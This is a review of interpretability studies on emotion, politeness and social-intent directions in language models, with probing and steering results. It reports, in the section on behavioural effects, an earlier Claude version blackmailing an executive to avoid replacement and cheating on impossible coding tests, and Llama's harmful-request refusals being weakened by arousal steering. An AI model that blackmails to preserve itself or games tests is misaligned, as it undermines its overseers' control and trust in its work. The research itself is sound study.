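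Choi and Weber describe the V as evidence of modest non-linearity. They compared straight-line distances with distances along a chain of neighbouring emotions, which would follow the V around its corner. When they reduced the map to one dimension, using distances along the chain kept neighbouring emotions together noticeably better. With two or more dimensions, the two methods did about equally well.

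We should expect this from a V-shaped arrangement. A V fits on a plane without distortion, but fitting it on a straight line means folding the arms together or flattening them out. The finding counts against a single emotion direction but is compatible with a linear subspace of two or more dimensions. Choi and Weber likewise conclude that linear methods approximate the structure well.

They also found that the distances between emotions do not reduce to two dimensions. By a standard measure, the variation among the 20 emotions in Gemma spans about 17 dimensions, and the variation among the 16 in Mistral spans between 9 and 14. These numbers may be high partly because they used accuracy as the distance. Most pairs in Gemma were easy to separate, with an average accuracy above 90%, so all the emotions counted as roughly equally far apart. Placing 20 points at equal distances takes 19 dimensions,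 whatever the points represent. Still, the result agrees with the finding that 59% of the variance in Claude lies outside the first two components, so valence and arousal, though the most recognisable part of the arrangement, account for less than half of it.

### Whose emotion the vectors record

The open-model studies used single comments or stories, which usually have one main character. Sofroniew and colleagues also studied conversations, where the user and the assistant may differ in emotion.

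They wrote eight messages in which the user's mood should not match the reply's. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is "sure it's nothing to worry about". They scored the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The scores at the colon predicted the reply better: they had a correlation of 0.87 with the average scores over its first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for the scores at the end of the user's message.

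The same vector therefore reflects the user's emotion in one place and the tone of the coming reply a few tokens later. Sofroniew and colleagues call this the "operative" emotion, the one relevant to the text the model is processing or about to produce, which may differ from the emotion the speaker expresses. In another message, a user feels "really great" after taking Tylenol and asks for more. The "terrified" score in the later layers was higher when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, even within the user's cheerful message.

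To separate the two speakers' emotions, the researchers had Claude write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and assigned each speaker an emotion at random. They could then compute four kinds of vector for each emotion, depending on whose emotion they labelled and whose words they used to compute the vector.

| | Label is the human's emotion | Label is the assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
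| Activations from the human's turns | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Activations from the assistant's turns | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The present-speaker vectors were very similar whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and the two kinds of other-speaker vector were also very similar. For the same emotion, the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles. This suggests that the model does not have one set of directions for the human and another for the assistant. If it did, the vectors for the human's emotions would resemble each other regardless of who was speaking, as would those for the assistant's. The vectors from the original stories were closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones.

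Each set still arranges the emotions in much the same way. In four dimensions, for example, the present speaker's joy and anger could be (1,0,0,0) and (−1,0,0,0), while the other speaker's could be (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,−1,0). Joy is the opposite of anger in both sets, but a probe for the present speaker's anger would score zero when only the other speaker is angry.

Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced very similar vectors, so the model evidently reuses the same two sets of vectors for any pair of characters. The researchers found no set reserved for the assistant, though they could not rule out that one exists.

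The other-speaker vectors also seem to encode part of the response that the emotion calls for. The vector for the other speaker's anger was closest to the present speaker's vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of 0.33–0.36. The researchers tested this by steering the model's reply to "Hi, Claude." Adding the vector for the other speaker's anger produced an apology, and adding the vector for their nervousness produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help." Many of the steered replies were barely coherent, so these examples are only suggestive. The link could also have come from the dialogues, if Claude more often paired an angry human with an apologetic assistant than with a cheerful one when writing them.

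So far the evidence for this separation of speakers comes from one model. The separation matters for any study of how a reader judges a writer, because a probe trained on one speaker's state may fail completely on the other's.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction in Claude that would represent a character's emotion at every token, even when the emotion had no bearing on the words. The human equivalent is staying sad after bad news while discussing something else.

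The study began with characters who hide what they feel. Claude wrote dialogues using 15 emotions, in which a character feels one emotion but displays another, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 possible combinations. A short introduction stated the hidden emotion. In one example, Cameron is desperate after missing a promotion but discusses it calmly with a colleague.

The vectors for hidden emotions turned out to represent specifically the deflection of an emotion, so the researchers call them emotion deflection vectors. In ordinary texts, the one for hidden anger was active when people said things like "I am not angry" in situations that would make most people angry. When the researchers added the vector for hidden desperation to a story about a man whose marriage was failing, he replied "I'm not desperate. I'm just a little down." The deflection vectors have very low cosine similarity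 to the story-based vectors for the same emotions.

The researchers then trained a single logistic regression probe on five kinds of text to identify a character's emotion from that character's turns. They tested it on the 10% of texts they had held out, where guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
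| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story that features another emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the training texts. When they applied it to a large collection of ordinary documents, its scores were very low everywhere, and the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. The probe still looks successful by the usual standard, because it seems to detect an emotion that the words do not express.

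The held-out texts shared these peculiarities because they came from the same process. Each began with an introduction describing the character's emotion, and attention heads can carry that information to later tokens. In four of the five kinds of text, Claude also had access to the emotion when it wrote the character's lines, so the wording may contain traces of that emotion.

The neutral conversations help separate these explanations. Their dialogues already existed and Claude wrote only the introductions, so the characters' lines could not contain traces of the emotion. The probe's accuracy fell to about half its level elsewhere, which suggests that such traces contributed a good deal. It was still well above chance, so some information from the introduction reached the neutral lines. This does not establish a lasting emotional state, because the probe may be detecting only which kind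 of introduction came before.

A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Sofroniew and colleagues also point out that a transformer may not need one, because its attention heads can retrieve a character's emotion from earlier tokens whenever it becomes relevant. They saw signs of this in 16 short texts about two people with different emotions. When a later sentence mentioned one of them again, the score for that person's emotion rose in the later layers, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low.

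### Effects on preferences and behaviour

To find out whether the model uses the emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues measured its preferences among 64 activities. They asked it to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They then used the answers to calculate an Elo score for each activity, with higher scores for activities the model chose more often. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583.

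These Elo scores correlated with the emotion vectors' scores on the words describing each activity, at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". The researchers then steered half of the activities by adding an emotion vector to the tokens that described them, and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that was evenly matched with another would then win 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

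The researchers repeated the steering experiment with 35 emotion vectors. The better a vector predicted preferences without steering, the more steering with it changed them (correlation 0.85). This is stronger evidence than most steering experiments provide, because it connects what a vector predicts in ordinary use with its effect when added. They added the vectors only at the descriptions, not where the model answers, so the vectors could not directly raise the score of "A" or "B".

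Much of the effect may come from valence alone, meaning how pleasant an emotion is. Valence had a correlation of 0.76 with how well an emotion predicted preferences, and a single sentiment direction might have produced a similar pattern. Part of the change in preference may also reflect a misreading of the options. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation, and when steered with "blissful" at that strength, the model no longer described defrauding elderly people as fraud and wrote instead about "making someone's day brighter".

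The correlation between emotion scores and preferences was about the same at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

In one test, an earlier version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Much weaker steering towards "desperate" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. On programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, the cheating rate was about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" and about 70% with strong steering towards it.

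Sun and colleagues steered Llama along their valence and arousal axes while it continued neutral stories and answered factual questions. A separate model rated the valence and arousal of the responses from 1 to 5. Steering along the valence axis raised valence by 0.75 in one direction and lowered it by 0.73 in the other. Steering along the arousal axis raised arousal by 0.50 in one direction but lowered it by only 0.16 in the other. Steering towards positive valence also raised arousal by 0.49, almost as much as steering along the arousal axis did. The effects of the two axes therefore overlap, even though the axes are at right angles.

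Steering Llama along the arousal axis also changed how often it refused harmful requests. On one set of these requests, steering towards higher arousal at a strength of 0.30 lowered the refusal rate from 86.5% to 59.5%, while steering along random directions had almost no effect. Sun and colleagues suggest an explanation they call lexical mediation. Refusals usually begin with words such as "I can't", and helpful answers with words such as "Here". The output vectors for these two groups lie in different parts of the valence–arousal plane, so adding arousal directly makes the refusal words less likely.

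Sun and colleagues tested this by freezing the scores of 21 typical opening words at their values from the start of the response. Without steering, freezing lowered the refusal rate from 86.5% to 26%, so these words clearly affect refusal. Steering towards lower arousal raised the rate from 86.5% to 90% without freezing and from 26% to 44% with it. The increase was therefore larger with the scores frozen, although Sun and colleagues say that the effect of steering collapsed. The frozen scores may have included some of the effect of steering, so the test doesn't show how much of that effect passes through these words.

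The two research groups got different results on flattery. Sun and colleagues found that lower arousal made Llama less likely to agree with a user's stated political opinions, reducing agreement from 78% to 61%. Sofroniew and colleagues found that "calm", a low-arousal emotion, made Claude more inclined to go along with users' implausible beliefs. These results don't directly contradict each other, because "calm" is also pleasant and the models and tests differed. Still, an effect of arousal in one model and task may not carry over to another.

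Strong steering can also make the text less coherent. Choi and Weber steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct towards joy or anger while it wrote single sentences. Three people who did not know which was which rated the sentences from 1 to 10. Average pleasantness was 7.3 with joy and 1.1 with anger, but average coherence also fell, from 8.5 with joy to 2.4 with anger. About 40% of the recognisable words in the angry sentences were swear words. The anger direction clearly influences the output, but the results were closer to strings of abuse than to angry sentences.

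### What post-training changed

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the post-trained version. Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, including instruction tuning. They scored the same emotion vectors in both models at the colon before the assistant's reply. Some prompts were neutral, and others were emotionally charged or asked about the model's own situation, such as the prospect of Anthropic withdrawing it.

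Scores across emotions followed a similar pattern in the two versions, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Post-training raised the scores for "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" and lowered those for "spiteful", "playful" and "exuberant". The changes were similar on neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. Post-training therefore seems to have made the tone of the replies calmer and less cheerful in general, not only in difficult situations.

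Anthropic's shorter account concludes that the model's emotion vectors come from pretraining, while post-training shapes when they are active. The comparison only partly supports this. The researchers computed the vectors from the finished model and assumed they meant the same in the base model. They did not compute a separate set from the base model to check whether post-training had changed the directions.

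Two other results make the assumption more plausible. The vectors predicted the base model's preferences among the 64 activities, and steering with them changed those preferences in the expected way, with a correlation of 0.87 between prediction and effect. Choi and Weber also found the valence–arousal arrangement in the base versions of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using only those models' activations. Pretraining alone is evidently enough to produce the arrangement, but nobody has yet checked whether it also produces the separate vectors for the two speakers.

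The four words on the list closest to distrust all had lower scores after post-training. The average cosine with the activations fell from −0.022 to −0.032 for "suspicious", from −0.006 to −0.021 for "skeptical", from −0.018 to −0.024 for "paranoid" and from −0.024 to −0.032 for "vigilant". The scores at this token mainly predict the tone of the reply, so post-training most likely made Claude's replies sound less suspicious. Detecting a change in how trustworthy users appear to the model would require a different measurement, taken from the user's words and labelled with a reader's judgement of them.

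## Politeness and honorific register

Politeness is a way of showing regard for another person's standing. Unlike an emotion, which can belong to one person, it depends on a relationship, so "Send me the file" may be fine between close colleagues but rude to a stranger. Writers show politeness with markers such as "please", thanks, hedges like "possibly" and, in some languages, honorific verb forms. They also use strategies such as hinting at a request instead of making it. A probe trained on polite and rude texts could score well by detecting the markers alone.

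In 1978, the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argued that politeness works in much the same way in all languages. In their theory, which is the best known, a request threatens the listener's "face", or social standing, and speakers soften it according to how distant or powerful the listener is. Other researchers dispute that the theory applies to all languages.

The standard English data come from the Stanford Politeness Corpus, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues released in 2013. They collected requests from online discussions, including those between Wikipedia editors, and had people rate their politeness. Researchers usually keep only the requests rated in the top and bottom quarters, which removes the hardest cases. *TyDIP* (Srinivasan and Choi, 2022) provides similar ratings for 500 requests in each of nine other languages. The ratings of two native speakers had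 an average correlation of only 0.46, so the labels partly reflect individual judgment.

In the Stanford data, thanks and the words "could" and "would" go with higher politeness ratings, and starting a sentence with "I" goes with lower ones. A marker's effect can also depend on its position. A rating guide in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) counts "please" as polite in the middle of a sentence but as part of a command at the start. Srinivasan and Choi found that politeness and formality labels aren't interchangeable, although their politeness classifier rated the formal version of a sentence as more polite than the informal one.

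### Honorifics in a Japanese–English model

Japanese expresses politeness through grammar. *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion* (Sekizawa and Yanaka, 2023) describes two kinds of honorific verb. If a teacher praises someone, *hometa* ("praised") becomes *homete-irasshatta*, which honours the person acting. If the speaker visits a teacher, *tazuneru* ("visit") becomes *ukagau*, which honours the person visited. Choosing the right form therefore requires knowing the speaker's relationship to the people mentioned.

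Florian Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, looked for such distinctions in TinySwallow-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model with 28 layers. (This is a different author from the Braun who tested steering on 36 behaviours.) The study covers four features:

- honorific register, such as the verb form a junior employee should use with a client's senior manager
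- implicit subjects, where the reader must work out who an unstated subject refers to
- in-group and out-group reference, as in the choice between *ageru* and *kureru*, which both mean "give" but take different perspectives
- indirect refusal, such as declining with *chotto…* ("it's a little…")

Each feature had 56 items. Each item had two prompts that described different scenarios, along with an appropriate and an inappropriate continuation. Florian Braun fitted logistic regression probes at every layer, using 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. One set of probes read the last token of the prompt, and another read the last token of the continuation. The baseline was a random direction with its cut-off at the median training score. The table gives balanced accuracy at the best layer, with the layer in brackets for the probes.

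| Feature | Probe, before continuation | Random, before | Probe, after continuation | Random, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honorific register | 95.9% (15) | 64.1% | 100% (3) | 52.4% |
| Implicit subject | 47.6% (20) | 51.8% | 60.6% (18) | 54.1% |
| In-group or out-group | 37.6% (27) | 54.1% | 52.4% (19) | 58.8% |
| Indirect refusal | 95.3% (17) | 57.1% | 100% (1) | 64.7% |

Honorific register and indirect refusal could be decoded before the continuation, but the other two features could not. A mean-difference vector did nearly as well as the probe on honorifics (94.7%) but less well on indirect refusal (85.3%).

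The perfect scores after the continuation are the least informative results in the table, because by then the probe has access to the words that distinguish the two continuations. A Japanese verb usually comes at the end of its clause, and its ending often marks politeness, as when *suru* ("do") becomes *shimasu*, so the last token may contain the marker itself. At layers 1 and 3, the model has hardly begun to combine the words into a representation of the social situation, so a perfect score there most likely reflects the form of the words. Florian Braun draws the same conclusion and relies on the probes applied to the prompt.

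Those probes avoid that problem because the model has not yet written a verb. But they have to distinguish the scenarios, and one that calls for honorifics may mention a client or a manager where the other mentions a friend. A probe could succeed by detecting these nouns. A bag-of-words classifier fitted to the prompts would show how much the nouns explain. The random direction's 64.1% also suggests that the two kinds of prompt differ in many ways, although choosing the best of 28 layers would raise that figure somewhat even if they did not.

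The scores below 50% also need explaining, because a useless probe should score about 50% and the best of 28 should score slightly more. Florian Braun's interpretation, that there is no linear direction to find, would not by itself explain them. The scores may be low because the splits separated the two prompts of an item. If a probe learns that one prompt belongs to the first scenario, it will tend to give the near-identical partner the same label, which is always wrong. Keeping both prompts on the same side of the split would remove this effect. Until someone does so, the low scores are weak evidence that the model does not encode these features.

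### The behavioural check

Florian Braun then tested whether the model's preference between the two continuations changed with the scenario. Braun scored each continuation by its log-probability per token, because longer texts are otherwise less probable. The flip rate is the share of items for which the preferred continuation changed.

| Feature | Correct in first scenario | Correct in second scenario | Flip rate |
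|---|---|---|---|
| Honorific register | 55.4% | 33.9% | 92.9% |
| Implicit subject | 60.7% | 46.4% | 76.8% |
| In-group or out-group | 82.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Indirect refusal | 0.0% | 1.8% | 42.9% |

Florian Braun concludes that the model uses honorific register and works out implicit subjects and in-group reference while generating text. On this reading, indirect refusal is a reason for caution about probes, since a probe could decode it at 95.3% but the preference changed less than half the time. Braun attributes this to the test items, because the prompts differed in more than the intended feature and the indirect refusals were longer than the direct ones.

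However, the flip rates are inconsistent with the accuracies in the same table. For honorifics, the reported flip rate is 92.9%, but the model was correct on 31 of the 56 items in the first scenario and 19 in the second, which makes that rate impossible. If each scenario has its own correct continuation, a flip means being right in both scenarios or wrong in both. At most 19 items can be right in both, which leaves 25 wrong in both, so the flip rate can't exceed 44 out of 56, or 79%. If the same continuation is correct in both scenarios, a flip means being right in exactly one, and the limit is 50 out of 56, or 89%. For indirect refusal, the reported flip rate is 42.9%, but the accuracies imply either 98% or 2%.

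The table's columns may come from different calculations. According to the caption, the figures are corrected for length, but elsewhere the paper reports the 0% accuracy on indirect refusal as the result without that correction. If the accuracies for honorifics are right, the model chose the appropriate form no more often than chance. It might detect the scenario without identifying the appropriate form.

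A flip also shows only that the scenario affects the output, not that the direction found by the probe causes the change. Florian Braun proposes adding the mean-difference vector to the activations but has not yet tested this. The study therefore supports only the claim that one small instruction-tuned model linearly encodes something that distinguishes situations requiring honorifics from those that don't.

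### What fine-tuned classifiers show

Much of the research on politeness trains models on politeness labels. Srinivasan and Choi fine-tuned two pretrained models, RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, on 1,926 English requests. The models classified 251 new requests with accuracies of 91.2% and 89.2%, compared with a majority-class rate of 53.7%. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the activations may not have encoded politeness beforehand, and finding out would require probing the original models.

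Fine-tuning can make a language model much better at converting sentences to honorific form. Sekizawa and Yanaka gave GPT-3 a description of who should use honorifics for whom and tested whether it produced the correct verb form. A version that relied on the prompt alone was right on 21.2% of simple sentences, while a version fine-tuned on 273 examples was right on 99.0%. The prompt-only score was low partly because the instruction was to write a "proper honorific sentence", and the model usually just added a polite ending. The fine-tuned version was right on only 23% to 45% of more complex sentences, so the training examples hadn't taught it a general rule.

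The multilingual results are the strongest hint that pretraining contributes something. XLM-RoBERTa was trained on politeness labels only in English but averaged 80.8% accuracy in the nine other languages, where chance is 50%. It must have used links between languages that it learned in pretraining. Those links might be no more than similar activations for "please" and its translations, which would be enough to transfer a classifier based on politeness markers.

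Word lists seem to miss part of politeness. In *REFLECT*, Youm, Stocks Natalias and colleagues (2026) gave a classifier based on BERT, another pretrained model, information about who does what to whom. This reliably improved its results on politeness but not on sentiment, as we would expect if politeness depends more on the relationship between the participants. The classifier was again trained on labels, so the result concerns what helps a model learn politeness.

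### What rude prompts show

Other studies vary a prompt's politeness and measure the effect on the answers. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,446 multiple-choice questions and added either "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" or "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" They ran the polite, rude and plain versions ten times on each of three models. Rudeness significantly lowered accuracy only on some humanities tasks, and only for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout. Most effects were no longer significant when the researchers combined the tasks in each field.

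Earlier results conflict on how rude prompts affect accuracy. Cai and colleagues cite one study in which rude prompts usually lowered accuracy and another, with 50 questions, in which the rudest prompts raised it from 80.8% to 84.8%. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, collected 22,500 prompts and responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, and found that the effects of politeness depended on the model and the language.

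None of this is direct evidence about whether politeness has a linear representation. Any added sentence changes the activations, and the rude one above also questions the model's ability, so a fall in accuracy could come from that suggestion or from the distraction. A model might also represent the rudeness clearly and still answer correctly, so unchanged accuracy is not evidence against a politeness direction.

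### Directions in frozen English models

The more relevant studies leave the model's weights frozen, and some of them examine formality. *Discovering Stylistic Variations in Distributional Vector Space Models via Lexical Paraphrases* (Niu and Carpuat, 2017) used subspaces of fixed word vectors to predict how formal a word is. *Representation Of Lexical Stylistic Features In Language Models' Embedding Space* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2023) showed that vectors for formality, complexity and figurativeness can be derived from the representations of pretrained models. It treats all three as matters of word choice, so its formality vector need not reflect any regard for the person addressed.

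Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Controller*, steered politeness in GPT-2 small, a base model. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at layer 6 into features, compared polite and impolite texts, and selected features that were active more often in one kind of text than the other. They added these features to the activations while the model continued a polite or impolite opening. The features and their proportions were fixed, so this amounts to adding a single vector. A Qwen model judged the results.

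| Steering strength | Polite openings continued impolitely | Impolite openings continued politely | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.0% | – |
| 0.1 | 23.4% | 10.3% | 15.4 |
| 0.3 | 52.4% | 26.6% | 34.8 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so the stronger steering made the text less fluent. The effect on politeness is large, especially when steering towards rudeness, but the researchers did not compare it with the effect of steering with random features of the same size. Sentiment could also explain part of the effect. When they steered the same model strongly towards negative sentiment, it produced strings of insults, which a judge would surely call impolite.

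In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used better controls and followed the direction through training. They described a character called Alex, who was either rude and impatient or warm and attentive, to versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining, and had each one continue sentences about him. They kept the coherent continuations that matched the description and computed the mean-difference vector between the rude and warm characters. The vector already made the model's writing ruder after 21 billion tokens, about 0.34% of pretraining.

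Random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect at the same strength. Across the four traits in the study, the real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect. Vectors from the base model also steered the instruction-tuned model. This is the best evidence that pretraining produces a direction related to politeness, and that this direction can affect what a model writes.

The meaning of the "impolite" vector is less certain. It changed during pretraining in parallel with the "evil" vector, so the two may share a component for hostility. The contrasting descriptions also differ in warmth and patience, not only in manners. *Persona Matters* (2026) built a similar vector by instructing a model to be blunt "without concern for social niceties or courtesy", which changes the politeness markers and the attitude together. None of these experiments tests how a model judges other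 people's politeness.

*Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (2024) switched off neurons linked to a style while a model rewrote text. In tests on formality and politeness, switching off the neurons for the original style made the model better at producing the new one. But switching off the neurons for either style made the text less fluent, so these neurons evidently affect more than style.

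### Separating politeness from its markers

The evidence that models represent politeness linearly is therefore thin compared with the evidence for sentiment or emotion. The missing control is a set of texts in which politeness markers vary independently of the writer's regard for the reader, as in these invented messages to a colleague.

| | Shows regard | Shows contempt |
|---|---|---|
| Has polite markers | "Could you please check this when you have time?" | "Could you please try thinking before you reply?" |
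| Has no polite markers | "You know this page best. The third link looks broken." | "The third link is broken. A child would have noticed." |

A researcher could train a probe on the top-left and bottom-right messages, where markers and regard agree, and test it on the other two kinds. The probe would get these right if it had learned politeness, but nearly all of them wrong if it had learned only markers. The test would also need rude praise and courteous bad news, because contempt is usually negative and a probe that had learned only sentiment could otherwise pass. In Japanese, the researcher could keep the verb form and change only the listener, since an honorific that suits a client may sound sarcastic to a close friend.

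## Social intent, personality and political stance

Social intent is what a speaker is trying to do to or with the listener, such as warn or flatter them. It is separate from the topic and the literal request. For example, if a teenager comes home at three in the morning and a parent asks, "Do you know what time it is?", the topic is the time and the literal request is for information, but the parent's intent is to scold the teenager.

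Speech act theory distinguishes between the words someone says, what the speaker does in saying them (the illocutionary act) and the effect on the listener (the perlocutionary effect). When someone tells off a teenager, the telling-off is the illocutionary act, and any shame the teenager feels is a perlocutionary effect. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) uses this division to separate a language model's behaviour from its consequences. Social intent corresponds to the illocutionary act. *DRInQ* (2026) groups illocutionary acts by purpose. Directives, for example, try to get the listener to do something, while expressives convey an attitude. A question can also serve as an insult, a warning or an invitation.

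To show that a probe detects intent, a researcher needs texts that differ in intent but whose topic and wording reveal as little about it as possible. The Japanese test of indirect refusal did not meet this requirement because its prompts differed in more than the feature it was meant to test.

### Dialogue acts in earlier models

Early research on intent served systems that book restaurants or order tickets. In *Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models*, Wu and Xiong (2020) compared 12 models, including BERT and GPT-2. Five of the models had been trained on dialogue. Wu and Xiong froze each model's weights and trained a single-layer classifier on its final activations. One task was to assign a user's request to one of 150 intents or to none. Another was to identify which of 13 dialogue acts a system's reply performed, such as "greet", "recommend" or "request".

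Most models had an F1 score above 75% on dialogue acts but below 30% on slots, which are details such as a price range or a departure time. Wu and Xiong also clustered the activations without using labels and measured how well the clusters matched the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.23 for dialogue acts, 0.19 for intents and 0.08 for slots.

Intent scores varied widely around the average. ConveRT, which was trained to pick the right reply to a Reddit comment, scored above 0.7, while nine of the 12 models scored below 0.2. Choosing a reply may require working out what the previous speaker wanted, so this kind of training could plausibly help a model encode intent.

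In this research, "intent" means the task the user literally asks for, so the labels don't separate intent from request. Dialogue acts are closer to social intent, but many of them use distinctive words. A bag-of-words classifier could recognise most greetings and goodbyes, for example.

### Recognition or criticism

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, July 2026) tests social intent much more directly. Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares a thing they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. The two versions differ only in their opening. The sender who wants recognition begins "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one," while the sender who wants criticism begins "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Both messages then end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

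The dataset had 120 messages, one of each kind for each of 60 objects, with eight phrasings of each intent. Kwon ran the messages through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and recorded the activation at the last position before the reply. The text at that position is the same in every message, so the activation can differ only if attention heads have brought information from the opening. Kwon trained a logistic regression probe on messages with seven of the eight pairs of phrasings, tested it on messages with the remaining pair, and repeated this for each pair.

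The probe's accuracy was 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24, and it stayed at 98% or above up to the last layer. With shuffled labels, accuracy never exceeded 61% at these three layers. A bag-of-words classifier tested on the same held-out phrasings scored 48%. The probe also scored 100% when Kwon held out whole objects instead of phrasings.

The 120 messages contain only 16 different openings, so the effective sample is smaller than 120. If the probe treats all messages with the same opening alike, 74% accuracy means it got about 12 of the 16 openings right. Guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. It would get all 16 right only once in 65,536 tries, so luck can't explain the result at layer 24.

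The bag-of-words baseline is weaker evidence than it seems. A bag-of-words classifier trained on words like "flaws" and "blunt" cannot use a word missing from its training data, such as "criticise", whereas a language model represents related words similarly. The probe might therefore be detecting a general difference between the vocabularies of pride and criticism. A fairer comparison would be a classifier fitted to the average of each message's word vectors, taken from the model's own lookup table.

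Kwon ran several further tests, which the table compares with bag-of-words classifiers.

| Test | Models | Probe | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | Six instruction-tuned | 100% | 46–48% |
| Stated intent | Two base | 99% | About 50% |
| Both openings contain a request | Four instruction-tuned | 89–100% | 69% |
| Intent implied by context | Six instruction-tuned | 87–95% | 65% |
| Support or help, implied by context | Six instruction-tuned | 71–86% | 57% |

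The base models were Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their results show that a model can make this distinction linearly decodable without instruction tuning.

The test with two requests addresses a flaw in the original messages. Only the openings that ask for criticism contain an instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Kwon therefore wrote new openings for recognition, such as "please just celebrate this with me", so that both kinds of message make an explicit request. The probe still did far better than the word counts, so it is not just detecting whether there is an instruction. But the two requests differ in content, so this test alone can't separate the sender's intent from what the sender literally asks for.

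In the next test, the sender does not mention praise or criticism in the opening. Someone who says that the object is "a birthday present for my mom" probably wants appreciation, while someone who plans to put it in a portfolio probably wants scrutiny. Because the sender never states a preference, this test is the study's best evidence that models infer intent.

Kwon varied warmth and intent independently because a birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio. A probe trained only on warm messages correctly classified 83% of neutral messages in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of what the probe learned from warm messages in Llama therefore does not carry over to neutral ones.

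A probe trained on the templates also classified all 23 messages that Kwon wrote without a template, such as "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone". Kwon also wrote the training messages, and describes the test as a basic check, not evidence about messages from real users.

### From representing an intent to acting on it

A model may represent what a sender wants but still reply as if it did not. Kwon counted how often models respected a wish for recognition by replying without offering feedback. Kwon used a word list to identify offers of feedback, and the resulting labels matched the majority of three human raters on 88% of 60 sampled replies. The table shows the results without steering and with steering towards recognition.

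| Instruction-tuned model | Wish respected by default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe identified the sender's intent correctly every time in all six models, but the first three often offered feedback that nobody had asked for. Intent still affected these three models' replies, as they offered feedback to 35–43% of senders who wanted recognition and to 68–80% of those who wanted criticism. Kwon's claim that they discard the intent is therefore too strong.

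Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted raised its rate from 65% to 93%. A vague instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%. The model can evidently withhold feedback, but it doesn't reliably do so when given only the sender's message.

Kwon first tried to steer the model with the mean-difference vector from layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, but this did not work. Kwon then used the logistic regression weights from layer 30. Adding this vector raised the rate from 65% to 82% at half strength and to 98% at full strength. Because both the method and the layer changed, we can't tell which made the difference. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, the improvement also held when Kwon chose the layer and strength using half of the objects and tested them on the other half.

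The controls are less convincing. Kwon steered 24 replies towards criticism and then towards recognition, and counted how many more contained feedback when steered towards criticism. The difference was 14 in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B, only slightly more than the largest differences from 48 random directions, which were 13 and 15. Some random directions may have come this close because the steering is very strong. At full strength, the added vector is as long as a typical activation at that layer. When replies could run to 100 tokens instead of 45, the difference fell to 4 in Qwen2.5-3B, well within the range of random directions, but only to 14 in Qwen2.5-7B.

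The vector may also suppress feedback in general. Steering towards recognition reduced feedback even for senders who had asked for criticism, from 77–80% to 7–12% in the two smaller Qwen models. Kwon argues that the vector represents intent and overrides the request, and reports as support that it is nearly at right angles to a direction fitted to whether replies contained feedback (cosines of 0.09–0.13). But Braun found, using differently worded prompts, that vectors pointing in different directions can have the same effect on behaviour. Steering would override a request for criticism under either explanation, so this test can't distinguish between them.

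The negative result was clearer for the distinction between support and help, which is whether a sender who describes a difficulty wants sympathy or a solution. The probe could decode which one the sender wanted, but steering along its direction had no more effect than steering along random directions.

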